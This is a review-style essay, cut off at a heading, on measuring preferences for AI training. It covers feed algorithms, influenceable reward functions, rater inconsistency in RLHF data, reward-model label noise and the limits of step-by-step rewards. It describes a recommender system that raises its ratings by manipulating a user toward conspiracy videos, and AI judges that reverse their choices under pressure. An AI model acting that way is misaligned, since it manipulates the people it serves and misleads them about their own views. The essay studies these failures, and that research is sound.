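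Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023), in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, compared what Twitter's engagement-based algorithm showed users with what those users said they wanted to see. For each of 806 users in February 2023, they collected the first ten tweets the algorithm had chosen and the ten most recent tweets from accounts the user followed. The users rated the tweets in mixed order, saying whether they wanted to see more like them.

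Users rated the algorithm's tweets higher overall than those in the chronological feed, but by only 0.06 standard deviations. They rated its political tweets 0.18 standard deviations lower than the chronological feed's political tweets. The algorithm's tweets also expressed more anger (by 0.47 standard deviations) and more hostility to the other political side (by 0.24). Twitter's own tests had found that people spend more time on the site with the algorithm, so engagement and stated preference conflicted on politics. The gap was modest, and the study tested only one version of one algorithm.

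Milli and colleagues then simulated a feed of the ten tweets each user had rated highest. It was less angry and less partisan than the algorithm's feed, but mainly because it left out tweets from the other side and attacks on the user's own side. Attacks on the other side were about as common as before. The researchers had only about 20 tweets per user to choose from, half of which the algorithm had picked for engagement, so polite tweets from political opponents may have been scarce. Still, the result suggests that people's considered preferences are not always more generous than their impulses.

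Braghieri, Levy and Trachtman found almost the reverse in a newer Facebook experiment, reported in *Frictions in News Consumption* (2026). They studied more than 3,000 American users, who followed news pages that were on average more partisan and less reliable than they said they wanted. Some of these users were shown a list of popular news pages that they could follow or unfollow with one click. Without any new information or encouragement, 71% of this group followed or unfollowed at least one page. The group added 1.90 pages on average, compared with 0.09 in a group that received information about reliability but no list.

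The groups that saw the list ended up with a mix of news closer to what they had said they wanted, and four weeks later they reported more satisfaction with the news on Facebook. The share of pages from the other political side more than tripled. So even a seemingly deliberate decision to follow a page may reflect habit and old suggestions more than a current preference.

The two studies asked about different things. A person may want to follow a respectable newspaper from the other political side and still dislike an angry tweet from it. The list was also politically balanced, and it guided people's choices, since only 6.3% of the first group added a news outlet that wasn't on it. Their choices within the list were far from random, but a different list would probably have produced a different mix, so stated preferences also depend on the options offered.

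In *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation*, Kim, Buntain and Ciampaglia (2026) found a similar gap in young adults, who often consume low-quality content although they prefer better. Some companies have begun to act on such gaps. Meta asks a random sample of viewers to rate, on a five-point scale, how well a video matches their interests, and uses the ratings to help rank videos (PPC Land, *Meta shifts Facebook Reels beyond engagement metrics with new user survey model*, 2026).

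A platform that replaces engagement with another goal doesn't necessarily lose much engagement. In *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) assigned 9,386 users of Facebook, Reddit and X to their normal feeds or to one of five alternatives for six months. They used a browser extension on desktop computers to change the feeds, for example by promoting constructive posts or adding reliable news.

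| Outcome, averaged over the five alternatives | Change |
|---|---|
| Time on Facebook | −0.37 minutes a day |
| Time on Reddit | −0.20 minutes a day |
| Time on X | +0.32 minutes a day |
| Hostility between political sides | −0.027 standard deviations |
| Users' reported experience | −0.038 standard deviations |

These effects are all small. The rise on X suggests that its algorithm wasn't even maximising the time people spent there. But users reported slightly worse experiences, mainly with the feed that added news and the one that challenged political stereotypes. A feed can therefore be better for politics, by this measure, without users liking it more. A designer who trains a system on survey answers is putting users' judgement ahead of both their clicks and the social goal.

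### When the system changes the preference

Feeds can change people, but each of these comparisons treats what a user wants as existing before the system acts. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, randomly assigned active American users of X to an algorithmic or a chronological feed for seven weeks in 2023. Switching from the chronological feed to the algorithmic one increased users' engagement and made their political opinions more conservative. If political opinions affect which posts people want, the algorithm was changing the preferences it was supposed to serve.

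In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024), Micah Carroll and colleagues extended the standard model of reinforcement learning to cases where a person's reward function can change over time and the system's actions can affect how it changes. A designer then has to decide which of the person's reward functions to use when evaluating the results.

Suppose a woman would rate a week of science videos at 5 and a week of conspiracy videos at 1. After one week of conspiracy videos, she would rate another at 12 and a week of science at only 2. A system has two weeks to fill:

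| Preferences that score both weeks | Science twice | Conspiracies twice |
|---|---|---|
| Those she has at the start | 5 + 5 = 10 | 1 + 1 = 2 |
| Those she has in each week | 5 + 5 = 10 | 1 + 12 = 13 |
| Those she has at the end | 5 + 5 = 10 | 12 + 12 = 24 |

A system that maximises a user's current ratings as they come in, or her final ratings, does best by turning her into a conspiracy theorist. Scoring everything by her initial preferences prevents this, but it would also rule out getting her to love string quartets that she now finds dull, a change most people would welcome. Her ratings can be the same in both cases, so they can't distinguish education from manipulation on their own.

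When a person's choices conflict, a reward designer could use the preferences she would endorse on reflection. Sen proposed something similar in 1977, that people can rank their own possible preference rankings. She might endorse a love of string quartets and reject a taste for conspiracy videos. But after watching those videos for a week, she might endorse her new outlook and pity her former self. The designer has to decide whether to use her judgment from before the change or after it, and beforehand she may be a poor judge of tastes she has never had.

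A more cautious standard requires unanimity, as Bernheim and Rangel's rule does. The system may act only if every version of her agrees that the result is at least as good as what would happen without it. If the alternative is two weeks of science, her initial self prefers science to conspiracies by 10 to 2, and her later self prefers conspiracies by 24 to 4. Because they disagree, the system would leave her tastes alone, and under the same standard it would never introduce her to string quartets.

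Having the system plan over a shorter period helps in some cases. A system that planned only for the coming week would choose science, by 5 to 1, because it would ignore the 12 she might give later. This approach fails if her tastes can change within the week, and it also gives up any benefit that takes longer to arrive.

Carroll and colleagues compared eight standards and found that each either encourages influence that people may not want or is too averse to risk, though they didn't prove that no better standard exists. Developers who assume that preferences are fixed still choose a standard. If they train a system to maximise a person's ratings over many weeks, they have chosen the one under which conspiracies score 13 and science scores 10.

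## Does the feedback used to train language models record real preferences?

Training depends on the answers raters give, whichever of their preferences a developer decides to use. A rater with no view about two chatbot replies still has to click something, and the data won't show that she was guessing. Opinion pollsters have known about this problem since 1964, when the political scientist Philip Converse found that on several issues, people's answers at different times were only weakly related. Researchers call an answer with no opinion behind it a non-attitude. In *Position*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue that some RLHF data may consist of non-attitudes, and that developers should check for them before deciding how to combine people's answers.

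### Scoring the same reply twice

Ghafouri and colleagues reanalysed two datasets. In *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024), 1,500 people talked with chatbots and scored 68,371 replies. In *PluriHarms* (2026), raters in the United States judged how harmful various requests to a chatbot were, from 0 to 100. Ghafouri and colleagues searched both for similar prompts that one person had scored at least 15 points apart, and found 136 such pairs out of 683 in PRISM (20%) and 240 out of 673 in PluriHarms (36%).

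The PRISM figure overstates the problem, because similar prompts can get different replies. Only 65 of the 136 pairs had the same reply, and someone who scores a good reply 80 and a bad one 40 is consistent. Ghafouri and colleagues also report that the typical PRISM rater gave conflicting scores on 56% of their similar pairs. That figure probably overstates the problem for the same reason, since PRISM participants scored about 2.5 replies to each message on average.

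A stricter search left 44 cases in which the prompt, the reply and the model were all identical. The two scores differed by 15 to 90 points, and by 35 on average. Ghafouri and colleagues sorted these cases into four types:

| Type | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude: the rater has no preference to report | 25 | "Hi there! How can I help you today?" scored 10, 50 and 100 |
| Constructed preference: she forms one from whatever stands out | 14 | A neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model scored 87 and 54 |
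| Measurement artefact: she misreads the reply or the task | 4 | A reply that only repeated the question scored 47 and 1 |
| Genuine but unsettled preference | 1 | A reply agreeing with a political opinion scored 63 and 85 |

Ghafouri and colleagues selected all 44 cases for being inconsistent, so the cases can't show how common inconsistency is. The researchers also relied on their own judgement of whether anyone could plausibly have a preference about the content. By that test, small talk almost has to count as a non-attitude, and all 18 cases of small talk did. Only four cases involved contested values, and the researchers classed none of those as non-attitudes. The evidence for non-attitudes therefore comes from greetings and factual questions, although Ghafouri and colleagues are most worried about moral and political judgements. Some of the swings may also reflect what a response was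 compared with. For example, a greeting might score 100 beside a clumsy rival and 50 beside an equally good one.

*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) gives a better idea of how often people change their minds. Participants compared pairs of replies to questions they had once asked ChatGPT. One reply in each pair drew on personal information about them. Three days later, ten participants repeated 75 of these comparisons without seeing their earlier choices.

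| First answer | Preferred the same reply again |
|---|---|
| "Much better" | 34 of 46 (74%) |
| "Slightly better" | 17 of 29 (59%) |
| All | 51 of 75 (68%) |

The other 32% includes both people who reversed their preference and people who switched to "about the same". Even so, participants' slight preferences were hardly more repeatable than coin tosses, even though they were judging replies to their own questions. The sample is too small to give precise rates.

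### Rewording a request, and removing raters

PluriHarms contains three pairs of requests that Ghafouri and colleagues judged to differ only in wording. One rater gave scores of 100 and 0 to two requests for ways to push a nuclear reactor past its safety controls.

| Subject of the requests | Average harm, first wording | Average harm, second wording | Raters whose scores differed by more than 30 |
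|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear reactor | 79.6 | 64.7 | 24% |
| Finding flaws in an app | 48.2 | 49.3 | 22% |
| Education of Goldman Sachs executives | 6.2 | 6.2 | 5% |

Over a fifth of raters gave very different scores to the two requests about the app, but the differences cancelled out, so the averages were almost equal. The differences didn't cancel out in the reactor pair. Wording alone may explain this, or the requests may not be quite equivalent, since one is about maximising power and the other is about ignoring alarms. A single researcher decided which pairs matched.

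Ghafouri and colleagues also report that leaving out the less consistent raters reverses the majority's verdict on whether a request is harmful for 18.6% of prompts. They measured each rater's consistency within a theme, such as privacy or self-harm:

inconsistency ratio = variance of her scores within the theme / average variance of random sets of her scores of the same size

A low ratio means that a rater's scores cluster by theme, not that she would give the same request the same score twice. Suppose one rater gives every request about animals 90 and every request about privacy 20, so her ratio is zero. Another rater gives requests in each theme anything from 20 to 90, depending on how much dangerous detail they ask for. His ratio is about 1, which Ghafouri and colleagues interpret as a sign of weak or absent preferences, although he may be the more careful judge.

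Raters with ratios below the median gave harm scores about 13 points higher than the rest, so keeping only their scores makes more requests count as harmful. Excluding the other raters could remove noise or remove people who draw finer distinctions. The size of the effect is also uncertain. In simulated panels of five, 17 verdicts changed when only the more consistent half of the raters voted, and 11 changed when only the less consistent half did. Seventeen matches 18.6% only if there were about 91 prompts, and any small panel will reverse some close verdicts by chance. Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge that nobody yet knows whether filtering raters this way produces better reward models.

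### Explaining a choice you didn't make

People often fail to notice when someone credits them with the opposite of what they chose, which psychologists call choice blindness. In a 2005 experiment, researchers asked people to pick the more attractive of two faces, then secretly swapped the photographs. Participants missed 87% of the swaps.

In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) repeated the experiment with chatbot replies. Fifty people each compared 20 pairs. After four of these choices, Wu showed them the rejected reply on the next page, told them they had selected it, and asked them to explain why. They objected to 18 of the 200 swaps, so 91% went undetected. One participant had picked a reply that traced Lucifer's name "morning star" to the planet Venus. When shown the rival reply, which called Lucifer a planet, the participant praised its accuracy.

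This doesn't mean that 91% of the original choices were arbitrary. Participants made each choice with both replies in view, then had to recall it with only one on the screen. They may have forgotten, stopped paying attention, or assumed they had clicked the wrong button. In 34.5% of the swaps, the explanation still matched the reply they had chosen. In another 35.5% it was too vague to match either reply, and in 21% it clearly drew on the swapped-in reply. Nine people who hadn't objected to any swap at the time described the swaps in a questionnaire afterwards.

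The experiment shows that a written explanation is a poor check on a rater's choice, because people can explain a choice they never made. Wu also cites earlier studies in which a swap influenced what people chose later, which suggests that some preferences form after the choice. But to find out whether an original choice was arbitrary, a researcher has to ask the rater to make the same choice again.

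### What happens to the reward model

Wu then tested how wrong labels affect reward models. He took about 160,000 comparisons published by Anthropic, reversed some of the labels at random, and trained reward models on the altered data. He measured the signal as the average gap between the scores of the preferred and rejected replies. The gap halved when 16.3% of labels were reversed for a small model, and when 32.6% were reversed for a larger one. But the small model's accuracy on new pairs fell by only 4.5 percentage points when 30% of labels were reversed.

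Under the Bradley-Terry formula, if raters prefer reply A to reply B 90% of the time, A's score is 2.20 higher than B's. If a fifth of the labels are reversed at random, A still wins 0.8 × 90% + 0.2 × 10% = 74% of comparisons, but the gap falls by about half, to 1.05. A smaller gap is appropriate when the data is less reliable. It weakens training only relative to the penalty for drifting from the starting model, which developers can lower.

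Reversing 10% of the labels also did some damage to the small model, which ranked 11% of test pairs differently from a model trained on the original labels. Accuracy fell by only 0.9 points because nearly as many of the changed rankings agreed with the test labels as disagreed with them. A developer who checks only accuracy would miss these changes.

Errors in close comparisons did the most harm, which matters because people are least sure about close pairs. When Wu reversed the labels on the 30% of pairs with the smallest gaps, the signal was nearly destroyed, while reversing the 30% with the largest gaps left most of it intact. But Wu reversed every label in the group, and a rater who guesses gets only about half wrong, so random guessing on a third of all pairs would reverse about a sixth of the labels.

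Wu also had each reward model pick the best of up to 64 replies. When half the labels were wrong, and so carried no information, its picks were no better than random. Yet the scores it gave its picks kept rising as it had more replies to choose from, so a developer who watched only those scores would have seen what looked like steady improvement.

### Ratings against rankings

Psychologists first found preference reversals by comparing choices with prices. Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023), in *Peering Through Preferences*, made a similar comparison for chatbot replies. Raters scored single replies from 1 to 7. Separately, they compared pairs of the same replies and could call them equal. The replies came from a model that is now several generations old. For 500 pairs, the two methods compared like this:

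| Result | Share of pairs |
|---|---|
| Both methods favoured the same reply, or both found a tie | 40.6% |
| One method found a tie and the other favoured a reply | 45.0% |
| The methods favoured opposite replies | 14.2% |

The methods disagreed on about 59% of pairs, but only 14% were outright reversals. Many of the ties may reflect the coarse scale, because two replies that both deserve about a 6 can still differ in quality. The replies in conflicting pairs were also closer in quality than those in the other pairs. Raters often disagreed even when they used the same method. One rater's comparison of two replies matched the majority verdict of three others only 62.7% of the time, with half credit if just one side called a tie. Disagreement between raters may therefore account for much of the conflict between methods.

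Bansal and colleagues found that which of two reward models performed better depended on how people judged the results. They trained one model on ratings and the other on rankings, both supplied by an AI model, and used each to pick the best of 64 replies. Human judges then compared the picks with replies from a reference model. When they judged by ranking, the ranking-trained system beat the reference 11.2 percentage points more often than the original chatbot had, and the rating-trained system 5.3 points more often. When they judged by rating, the gains were 4.3 points for the ranking-trained system and 5.0 for the rating-trained system. A developer who trains and tests with the same method may therefore overestimate how much the system has improved.

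Later work suggests that the conflict between ratings and pairwise choices shrinks when researchers combine many answers. *Measuring Scalar Constructs in Social Science with LLMs* (2025) compares experts' direct ratings of texts with Bradley-Terry scores fitted to other people's pairwise choices, and reports a rank correlation of 0.85. However, the raters were judging a property of the texts rather than how much they liked them, and the texts were not chatbot replies. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), two older OpenAI models judging competing replies gave them almost the same scores out of 10 on average. When the models had to pick a winner, they did, but they often picked a different one if asked again.

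Much of the disagreement between people also involves ties. In *Diffusion Large Language Models as Judges* (2026), one rater called a tie and the other picked a reply in 63% of disagreements between human raters. Raters comparing research ideas for *Distill, Debate, Discover* (2026) gave exactly the same verdict only 44% of the time, but they picked opposite sides only 10% of the time. Raters seem to disagree more about when a difference is worth reporting than about which option is better.

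### How much of this do existing methods absorb?

Defenders of standard methods can reply that Bradley-Terry is a random-utility model (a fixed score plus noise), so it already allows for unstable answers. If someone picks her favourite with probability *p* each time, she picks the same reply twice with probability:

p² + (1 − p)²

When *p* is 80%, this comes to 68%, the rate in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*. The same calculation gives about 85% for replies people called much better and 71% for those they called slightly better. These figures are probably a little low, because the calculation treats a switch to "about the same" as a reversal. So an unstable answer can still be evidence of a preference. Ghafouri and colleagues agree that a rater who chooses A in 75% of contexts has a weak preference worth learning.

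Their objection is that the model can't distinguish a weak preference from no preference, or from one that depends on the wording. In comparisons, confusing a weak preference with none does little harm. If raters choose at random between two greetings, the model gives the greetings equal scores, which is about right. The confusion does more harm in ratings. If two-thirds of raters give a greeting 90 and the rest answer at random, averaging 50, the greeting averages about 77, below a reply that every rater considered carefully and gave 80.

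Independent errors average out. In *LLMAdBench* (2026), a study of adverts in chatbot replies, researchers repeatedly split the ratings into random halves, and the preferences in the two halves matched almost perfectly, with a reliability of about 0.97. But both halves answered the same question on the same screen, so they would also have shared any bias from the wording.

Changes to the instructions seem to have modest effects. In *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), ten professional raters used reworded versions of the same guidelines, and their agreement (kappa) was 0.80, a drop of 0.07. People are also fairly consistent when the task is clear. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), raters judged how similar two replies were, and gave consistent answers when they later saw the same pair in reverse order. However, they did not have to judge which reply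 was better.

Developers can avoid some of these problems by using verifiable rewards, which come from automatic checks such as running a program against tests. These checks work for code and mathematics, but they cannot determine how blunt a chatbot should be with someone who is grieving. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that human feedback may become less central, but point out that developers still use it for safety training and personalisation.

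AI judges' choices can also be unstable. Wu told 15 models, most of them now outdated, that they had chosen the reply they had rejected, and nine almost always pointed out the error. But when Wu told models that the other reply was much better and to reconsider, the typical model switched its choice 91% of the time.

### Better questions

The cheapest remedy is to ask some questions twice. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest repeating 5–8% of each rater's items, with at least 20 others in between. For 10,000 ratings at 50 cents each, repeating 5% would add $250 to a cost of $5,000. They recommend 15 to 20 repeats per rater, which is enough to identify a rater who clicks at random but not to rank the others. If a rater gives the same answer on 16 of 20 repeats, her true consistency rate could plausibly be between about 58% and 92%. Repeats give a more precise estimate of consistency for the whole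 dataset or for a type of question.

Rewording 10–15% of the items would show which answers depend on the phrasing. Showing different versions to different raters costs little more, but it mixes the effect of wording with differences between the raters. Neither method detects raters who understand the question differently. One may take "helpful" to mean informative and another to mean comforting, and both may apply their own meaning consistently. Detecting this requires interviews or separate questions about accuracy and tone.

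Developers who find unstable answers have to decide whether to keep them. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* tests its reward model only on pairs where people called one reply much better, which left 291 of 821 judgements. That makes the labels more reliable, but the model's 72.8% accuracy doesn't measure how well it handles close calls. If developers also drop unstable answers from training, the reward model still has to score the kinds of replies that drew those answers, but with less evidence about them.

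"No preference" answers would help here if developers used them. Training on rankings can learn from a tie by counting it as half a vote for each reply, which pushes the replies' scores together. Bansal and colleagues let raters call two replies equal, but left those pairs out when training on rankings because they mistakenly held that the method can't learn from them. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues describe a training formula that does count ties this way, though they too set aside "can't tell" answers. Half a vote each is right for an indifferent rater, but not for one with a preferential gap.

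### Training people to fit the model

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tried to change how people answer. Using a delivery game like the one in Knox and colleagues' test, they steered some raters towards the partial-return model, which scores a clip by the rewards in it, and others towards the regret model, which scores it by the quality of the decisions. A control group received no guidance. The researchers tried three interventions: showing raters each clip's partial return or regret, training them to work it out, and changing the question. In the third, they replaced "Which path do you prefer?" with a question about which path had better immediate outcomes or which reflected better decision-making.

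| Intervention | People per group | Choices moved significantly towards | Learned reward function improved for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Showing the number | 39–43 | Both models | Both models |
| Training | 10 | Both models | Regret only |
| Training, then judging a different game | 10 | Partial return only | Both models |
| Changing the question | 9 | Partial return only | Both models |

Showing raters the number worked best, but it requires knowing the reward function that RLHF is supposed to discover. Training raters to use partial return made them follow the partial-return model more closely, but the learned reward function got worse. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues attribute this to the model itself, which can't determine some features of the rewards from clips of equal length.

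Changing the question is the easiest of the three to adopt, but the groups were very small and the researchers judged improvements in the reward function by looking at graphs. In a version of the game with random outcomes, neither new question moved choices significantly towards its intended model, and one moved them towards the other model.

Training could count as better measurement in these experiments because all the participants had learned the same rewards, and the researchers could check whether the reward function learned from their answers led to good driving. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues say they aim to change how people express their values, not the values themselves. That distinction is harder to make with chatbots. Teaching a rater to check a medical claim before judging a reply probably helps her apply a standard she already has, but teaching her to put accuracy before comfort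 may replace her standard with the developer's. Both kinds of training would make her answers more consistent.

Whether training or filtering raters is a problem depends on why the developer wants their answers. Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, distinguishes three roles. Raters may apply the designers' own judgement to more cases than the designers have time for, and the purpose of training is then to make them agree with the designers. They may provide evidence about facts, where training can make them more accurate, or about what the public thinks, where training can bias the sample. Or they may represent the public, with some authority to decide how the system behaves. Training representatives to reach a chosen answer takes that decision away from them. Filtering them by consistency might do the same, since in PluriHarms it would remove the more permissive half of the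 panel.

Raters may also change their answers without being trained to. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues cite studies in which raters who knew their answers would shape an AI system sometimes overrode their own judgement to teach it the norms they thought it should have. Such a rater may be giving a considered view of how the system should behave without revealing which reply she would rather receive, so a developer who wants to know both has to ask about each separately.

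A chatbot developer can't check rater training against known rewards, as the researchers did in the delivery game, because there is no definitive record of what people want from a chatbot. But the developer could build one system from trained raters' choices and another from untrained raters' choices, then ask people who had taken no part in the rating to try both and say which they would keep. Their answers might also depend on how the question was worded, but if they consistently rejected the system built from trained raters' choices, the training probably taught those raters someone else's values.

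## Which goals can a single reward number express?

Even a developer who knew exactly what a person wanted would still have to write it down as a reward function, and some goals may not fit that form. In 2004, however, the computer scientist Richard Sutton proposed the reward hypothesis, according to which everything people mean by "goals and purposes" can be thought of as maximising the expected sum of a number that a system receives step by step.

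The reward hypothesis is attractive because rewards are flexible and convenient. A designer can reward a system for winning a game or weigh safety against speed, and standard algorithms can plan one step at a time if each reward depends only on the latest step. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2022) adds that the hypothesis is especially important if intelligence is the ability to achieve goals, as the AI pioneer John McCarthy held. If the hypothesis is true, a system that could maximise any reward could achieve any goal.

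Silver, Singh, Precup and Sutton argued in *Reward is enough* (2021) that maximising one simple reward in a rich environment can produce abilities associated with intelligence, including perception, memory, language and social skill. A squirrel that only minimises its hunger, for example, has to recognise good nuts, remember where it buried them and mislead other squirrels about where they are. Their main example was AlphaZero, a program from 2017 that received 1 for winning a game of Go, −1 for losing and nothing in between, yet discovered new openings and learned to play safe when ahead.

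This doesn't imply that a reward function can express what people value. Silver and colleagues distinguish the two hypotheses and suggest that many different rewards would lead to similar abilities. If a squirrel would become just as clever by minimising pain, its cleverness isn't evidence that its reward was the right one.

### Keeping to the same side of the road

*On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) proved that no reward based only on the latest step can express certain tasks. In the paper's example, a system must take a different action in each of two states. Such a reward also cannot express the task of taking the same action in both states, for the same reason.

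Suppose a robot car alternates between two roads regardless of its actions. Its owner wants it to keep to the same side on both roads, but doesn't mind which side. On the first road, the car receives reward *a* for keeping left and *b* for keeping right. On the second, it receives *c* for keeping left and *d* for keeping right.

| First road, second road | Acceptable? | Reward per round trip |
|---|---|---|
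| Left, left | Yes | a + c |
| Right, right | Yes | b + d |
| Left, right | No | a + d |
| Right, left | No | b + c |

The rewards of the two acceptable policies add up to a + b + c + d, and so do the rewards of the two unacceptable ones. If both acceptable policies earned more than both unacceptable ones, the first sum would be larger, so no choice of the four rewards works. Discounting later rewards doesn't help, because it changes the weight of each road equally for all four policies.

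The owner could settle for rewarding the car whenever it keeps left. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, show that for any policy with one fixed action for each state, there is a reward function that makes it optimal. But if keeping left earns 1 and keeping right earns 0, the car earns 1 per round trip for switching sides and 0 for keeping right throughout, even though the owner finds keeping right throughout perfectly acceptable. Skalse and Abate argue that such errors matter because training rarely finds the best policy in a complex environment, so a reward function also has to rank imperfect policies correctly.

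Tasks like this also arise outside contrived examples. Abel and colleagues generated random sets of acceptable policies in small environments, most with four states and three actions. Under nearly every setting they tried, no reward function could express some of the sets. The share that could be expressed fell as the acceptable policies became less alike. Abel and colleagues also give an efficient algorithm that finds a suitable reward function or reports that none exists, but using it requires knowing how the environment works.

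Memory solves the owner's problem. If the state also records which side the car used last, she can pay 1 for staying on that side and 0 for switching. (Using several rewards at once is another option, since *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* (2023) proves that they can single out any set of fixed policies.)

### The fifth axiom

Bowling and colleagues identified exactly which goals a step-by-step reward can express. They represent a goal as a ranking of histories, which are sequences of everything a system observes and does, and of gambles over histories. If the ranking satisfies the four expected-utility axioms, every history has a utility *u*. A designer could then set each step's reward to the amount that step adds to the utility of the history so far. But that reward depends on the whole history, and if each step has two possible outcomes, there are over a billion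 possible histories of 30 steps.

For the reward to depend only on the latest step, the ranking must satisfy a fifth axiom, temporal indifference. Under this axiom, putting the same step in front of two futures can weaken a person's preference between them, by a factor that depends only on the step, but cannot strengthen or reverse it. The axiom seems to require a measure of how strong a preference is, and gambles provide one. Someone prefers A to B exactly as strongly as C to D if she is indifferent between a coin toss for A or D and a coin toss for B or C.

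The Markov reward theorem ("Markov" means that only the latest step counts) says that a ranking satisfies all five axioms if and only if expected utility represents it and the utilities follow this rule:

u(t·h) = r(t) + γ(t)u(h)

Here *t·h* is the history that starts with step *t* and continues with *h*, *r(t)* is the reward for that step, and the discount *γ(t)* is between 0 and 1. An empty history has a utility of 0. If a step has a reward of 2 and a discount of 0.9, putting it before histories with utilities of 10 and 0 gives histories with utilities of 11 and 2, so the gap shrinks from 10 to 9.

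Promises break the fifth axiom. Suppose a woman would rather stay at home than water her neighbour's plants, unless she has promised to water them. By the rule:

u(promise, home) − u(promise, water) = γ(promise) × (u(home) − u(water))

She prefers staying at home when she has made no promise, so the right-hand side can't be negative. But she prefers watering the plants after a promise, so the left-hand side must be negative. The car's owner violates the axiom in the same way, because the better side on the second road depends on what the car did on the first road.

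The remedy is again to enlarge the state, this time by adding a list of promises not yet kept. This has the same drawback as the redescription used for Sen's polite guest, which is that the designer has to know that promises matter. A reward model that reads a whole conversation can take account of a promise made at the start, so the fifth axiom is more of a constraint on systems that receive a separate reward for each step.

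Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh (2022), in *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making*, had already derived the same rule from the weaker condition that the past never changes how a person ranks possible futures. Their version allows a multiplier above 1, so a step can make everything after it matter more.

The theorem also depends on how preferences between histories determine preferences between policies. Bowling and colleagues assume that one policy is at least as good as another if, from some point on, its history so far is always at least as good as the other's. A policy could therefore count as better even if its history were worse for the first thousand years. Abel and Ho (2026), in *The syntax and semantics of goals*, call this a natural view but only one of several, and expect other assumptions to give different results.

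### Two kinds of caution

Skalse and Abate describe a choice between a guaranteed reward of 5 and an even chance of 11 or nothing. The gamble has the higher average, 5.5, but many people would take the 5. Someone who values her total reward at its square root prefers the guaranteed 5 if she has earned nothing so far, because √5 is about 2.24 and half of √11 is about 1.66. If she has already earned 100, she prefers the gamble, because √105 is about 10.25 and the average of √100 and √111 is about 10.27. Her best choice depends on what she has already earned, which the latest step doesn't show.

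Skalse and Abate proved that, for a fixed discount factor of at least 0.5, if two reward functions rank all possible histories in the same order, their totals can differ only in scale and by a constant. So no reward function has totals equal to the square roots or logarithms of another's.

Memory also works here if the state includes the running total, because the designer can then set each step's reward to the increase in the total's square root. Abel and Ho cite 2025 work by Ávila Pires and colleagues, who add such a "stock" to the state to handle goals like keeping a total within a range.

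A discount that varies from step to step, which Bowling's theorem allows and Skalse and Abate's does not, can sometimes replace memory. Suppose a person values a total G of non-negative rewards at 1 − exp(−G), a standard form of risk aversion. If the first step earns *x*, then:

u(t·h) = (1 − exp(−x)) + exp(−x) · u(h)

This has the form the theorem requires, with exp(−x) as the discount. Skalse and Abate say this kind of risk aversion is impossible to express, but that is true only if the discount is fixed.

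None of these methods can represent the preferences of Buchak's cautious chooser, who gives extra weight to a gamble's worst outcome and so violates the independence axiom. Expected reward is an average over possible histories, so it always satisfies that axiom, however much of each history the designer takes into account.

A penalty for variance has the same problem. Bowling and colleagues describe a system that first receives 0 or 1 at random and then chooses 0 or 1. With a large enough penalty, it should choose the opposite of what it received, so that the total is always 1. They say a richer state overcomes the difficulty. This is true of the best policy in this example, but not of the whole ranking. If the penalty is three times the variance, £1 for certain scores 1 and nothing scores 0, but an even chance of £1 or nothing scores 0.5 − 3 × 0.25 = −0.25. Mixing each of the two certain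 options equally with nothing therefore reverses their order, which independence forbids.

Independence rules out Buchak's kind of caution, but not every risk-sensitive goal. Someone who values a total at its square root is risk-averse, yet satisfies independence and violates only the fifth axiom. Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan (2024) therefore go too far in *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* when they say that independence rules out risk-sensitive goals.

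### Limits and fair shares

Bowling and colleagues show that goals with a limit on an average also violate independence. An example is an electric taxi that should earn as much as possible without using more energy, on average, than its solar panels supply.

| Plan | Average earnings | Average energy surplus |
|---|---|---|
| Short trips | £100 | 0 |
| Long trips | £300 | −10 |
| Stay at the depot | £0 | +10 |
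| Coin toss between short trips and depot | £50 | +5 |
| Coin toss between long trips and depot | £150 | 0 |

The owner prefers short trips to long ones because long trips exceed the limit. But if she mixes each equally with staying at the depot, both plans respect the limit, and she prefers the one with long trips because it earns more. Continuity also fails. She ranks short trips above staying at the depot, and staying at the depot above long trips, but no mixture of short and long trips is exactly as good as staying at the depot, because every such mixture exceeds the limit.

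An engineer might try to replace the limit with a price for energy. At £15 a unit, the coin toss between long trips and the depot scores £150, the most that any plan can get. But long trips every day also score £300 − £150 = £150, so the reward function doesn't favour the best permitted plan over one that breaks the limit. At a lower price, long trips every day score highest, and at a higher price, staying at the depot every day does.

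Skalse and Abate proved that a single reward function can express a goal that combines several reward functions only if the goal is a weighted sum of them. Suppose a designer wants to do as well as possible for whichever of two users does worse. One policy gives both users 4, another gives the first user 10 and the second nothing, and a third does the reverse. Her goal favors the even policy. But with positive weights *v* and *w*, that policy scores 4v + 4w, while the other two score 10v and 10w. Their average is 5v + 5w, so at least one of them scores higher than the even policy. Skalse and Abate compare their result to the economist John Harsanyi's theorem that, under certain conditions, a group's utility must be a weighted sum of its members' utilities.

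Whether memory helps depends on what the designer means by doing worse. If she cares about what each user actually ends up with, the state can track both users' totals and the reward can be the increase in the lower one. The even policy then earns 4 and the two lopsided policies earn nothing. If she instead compares the users' average totals over all possible outcomes, memory doesn't help, because no single reward function can express her ranking of the policies. She would rank a coin toss between the two lopsided policies above the even policy because it gives each user 5 on average, although one user will get nothing.

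Except in trivial cases, a weighted sum of rewards can't express strict priorities among them. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (2025) develops a separate set of axioms for such priorities.

Some instructions concern what a system could do, whether or not it does it. One of Skalse and Abate's examples is "You should always be able to return to the start". In a known building, a designer can list the rooms where a robot could get stuck and penalise entering them. But a different building needs a different list, and Skalse and Abate proved that no ordinary reward function expresses such an instruction in every environment.

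### Goals with gaps

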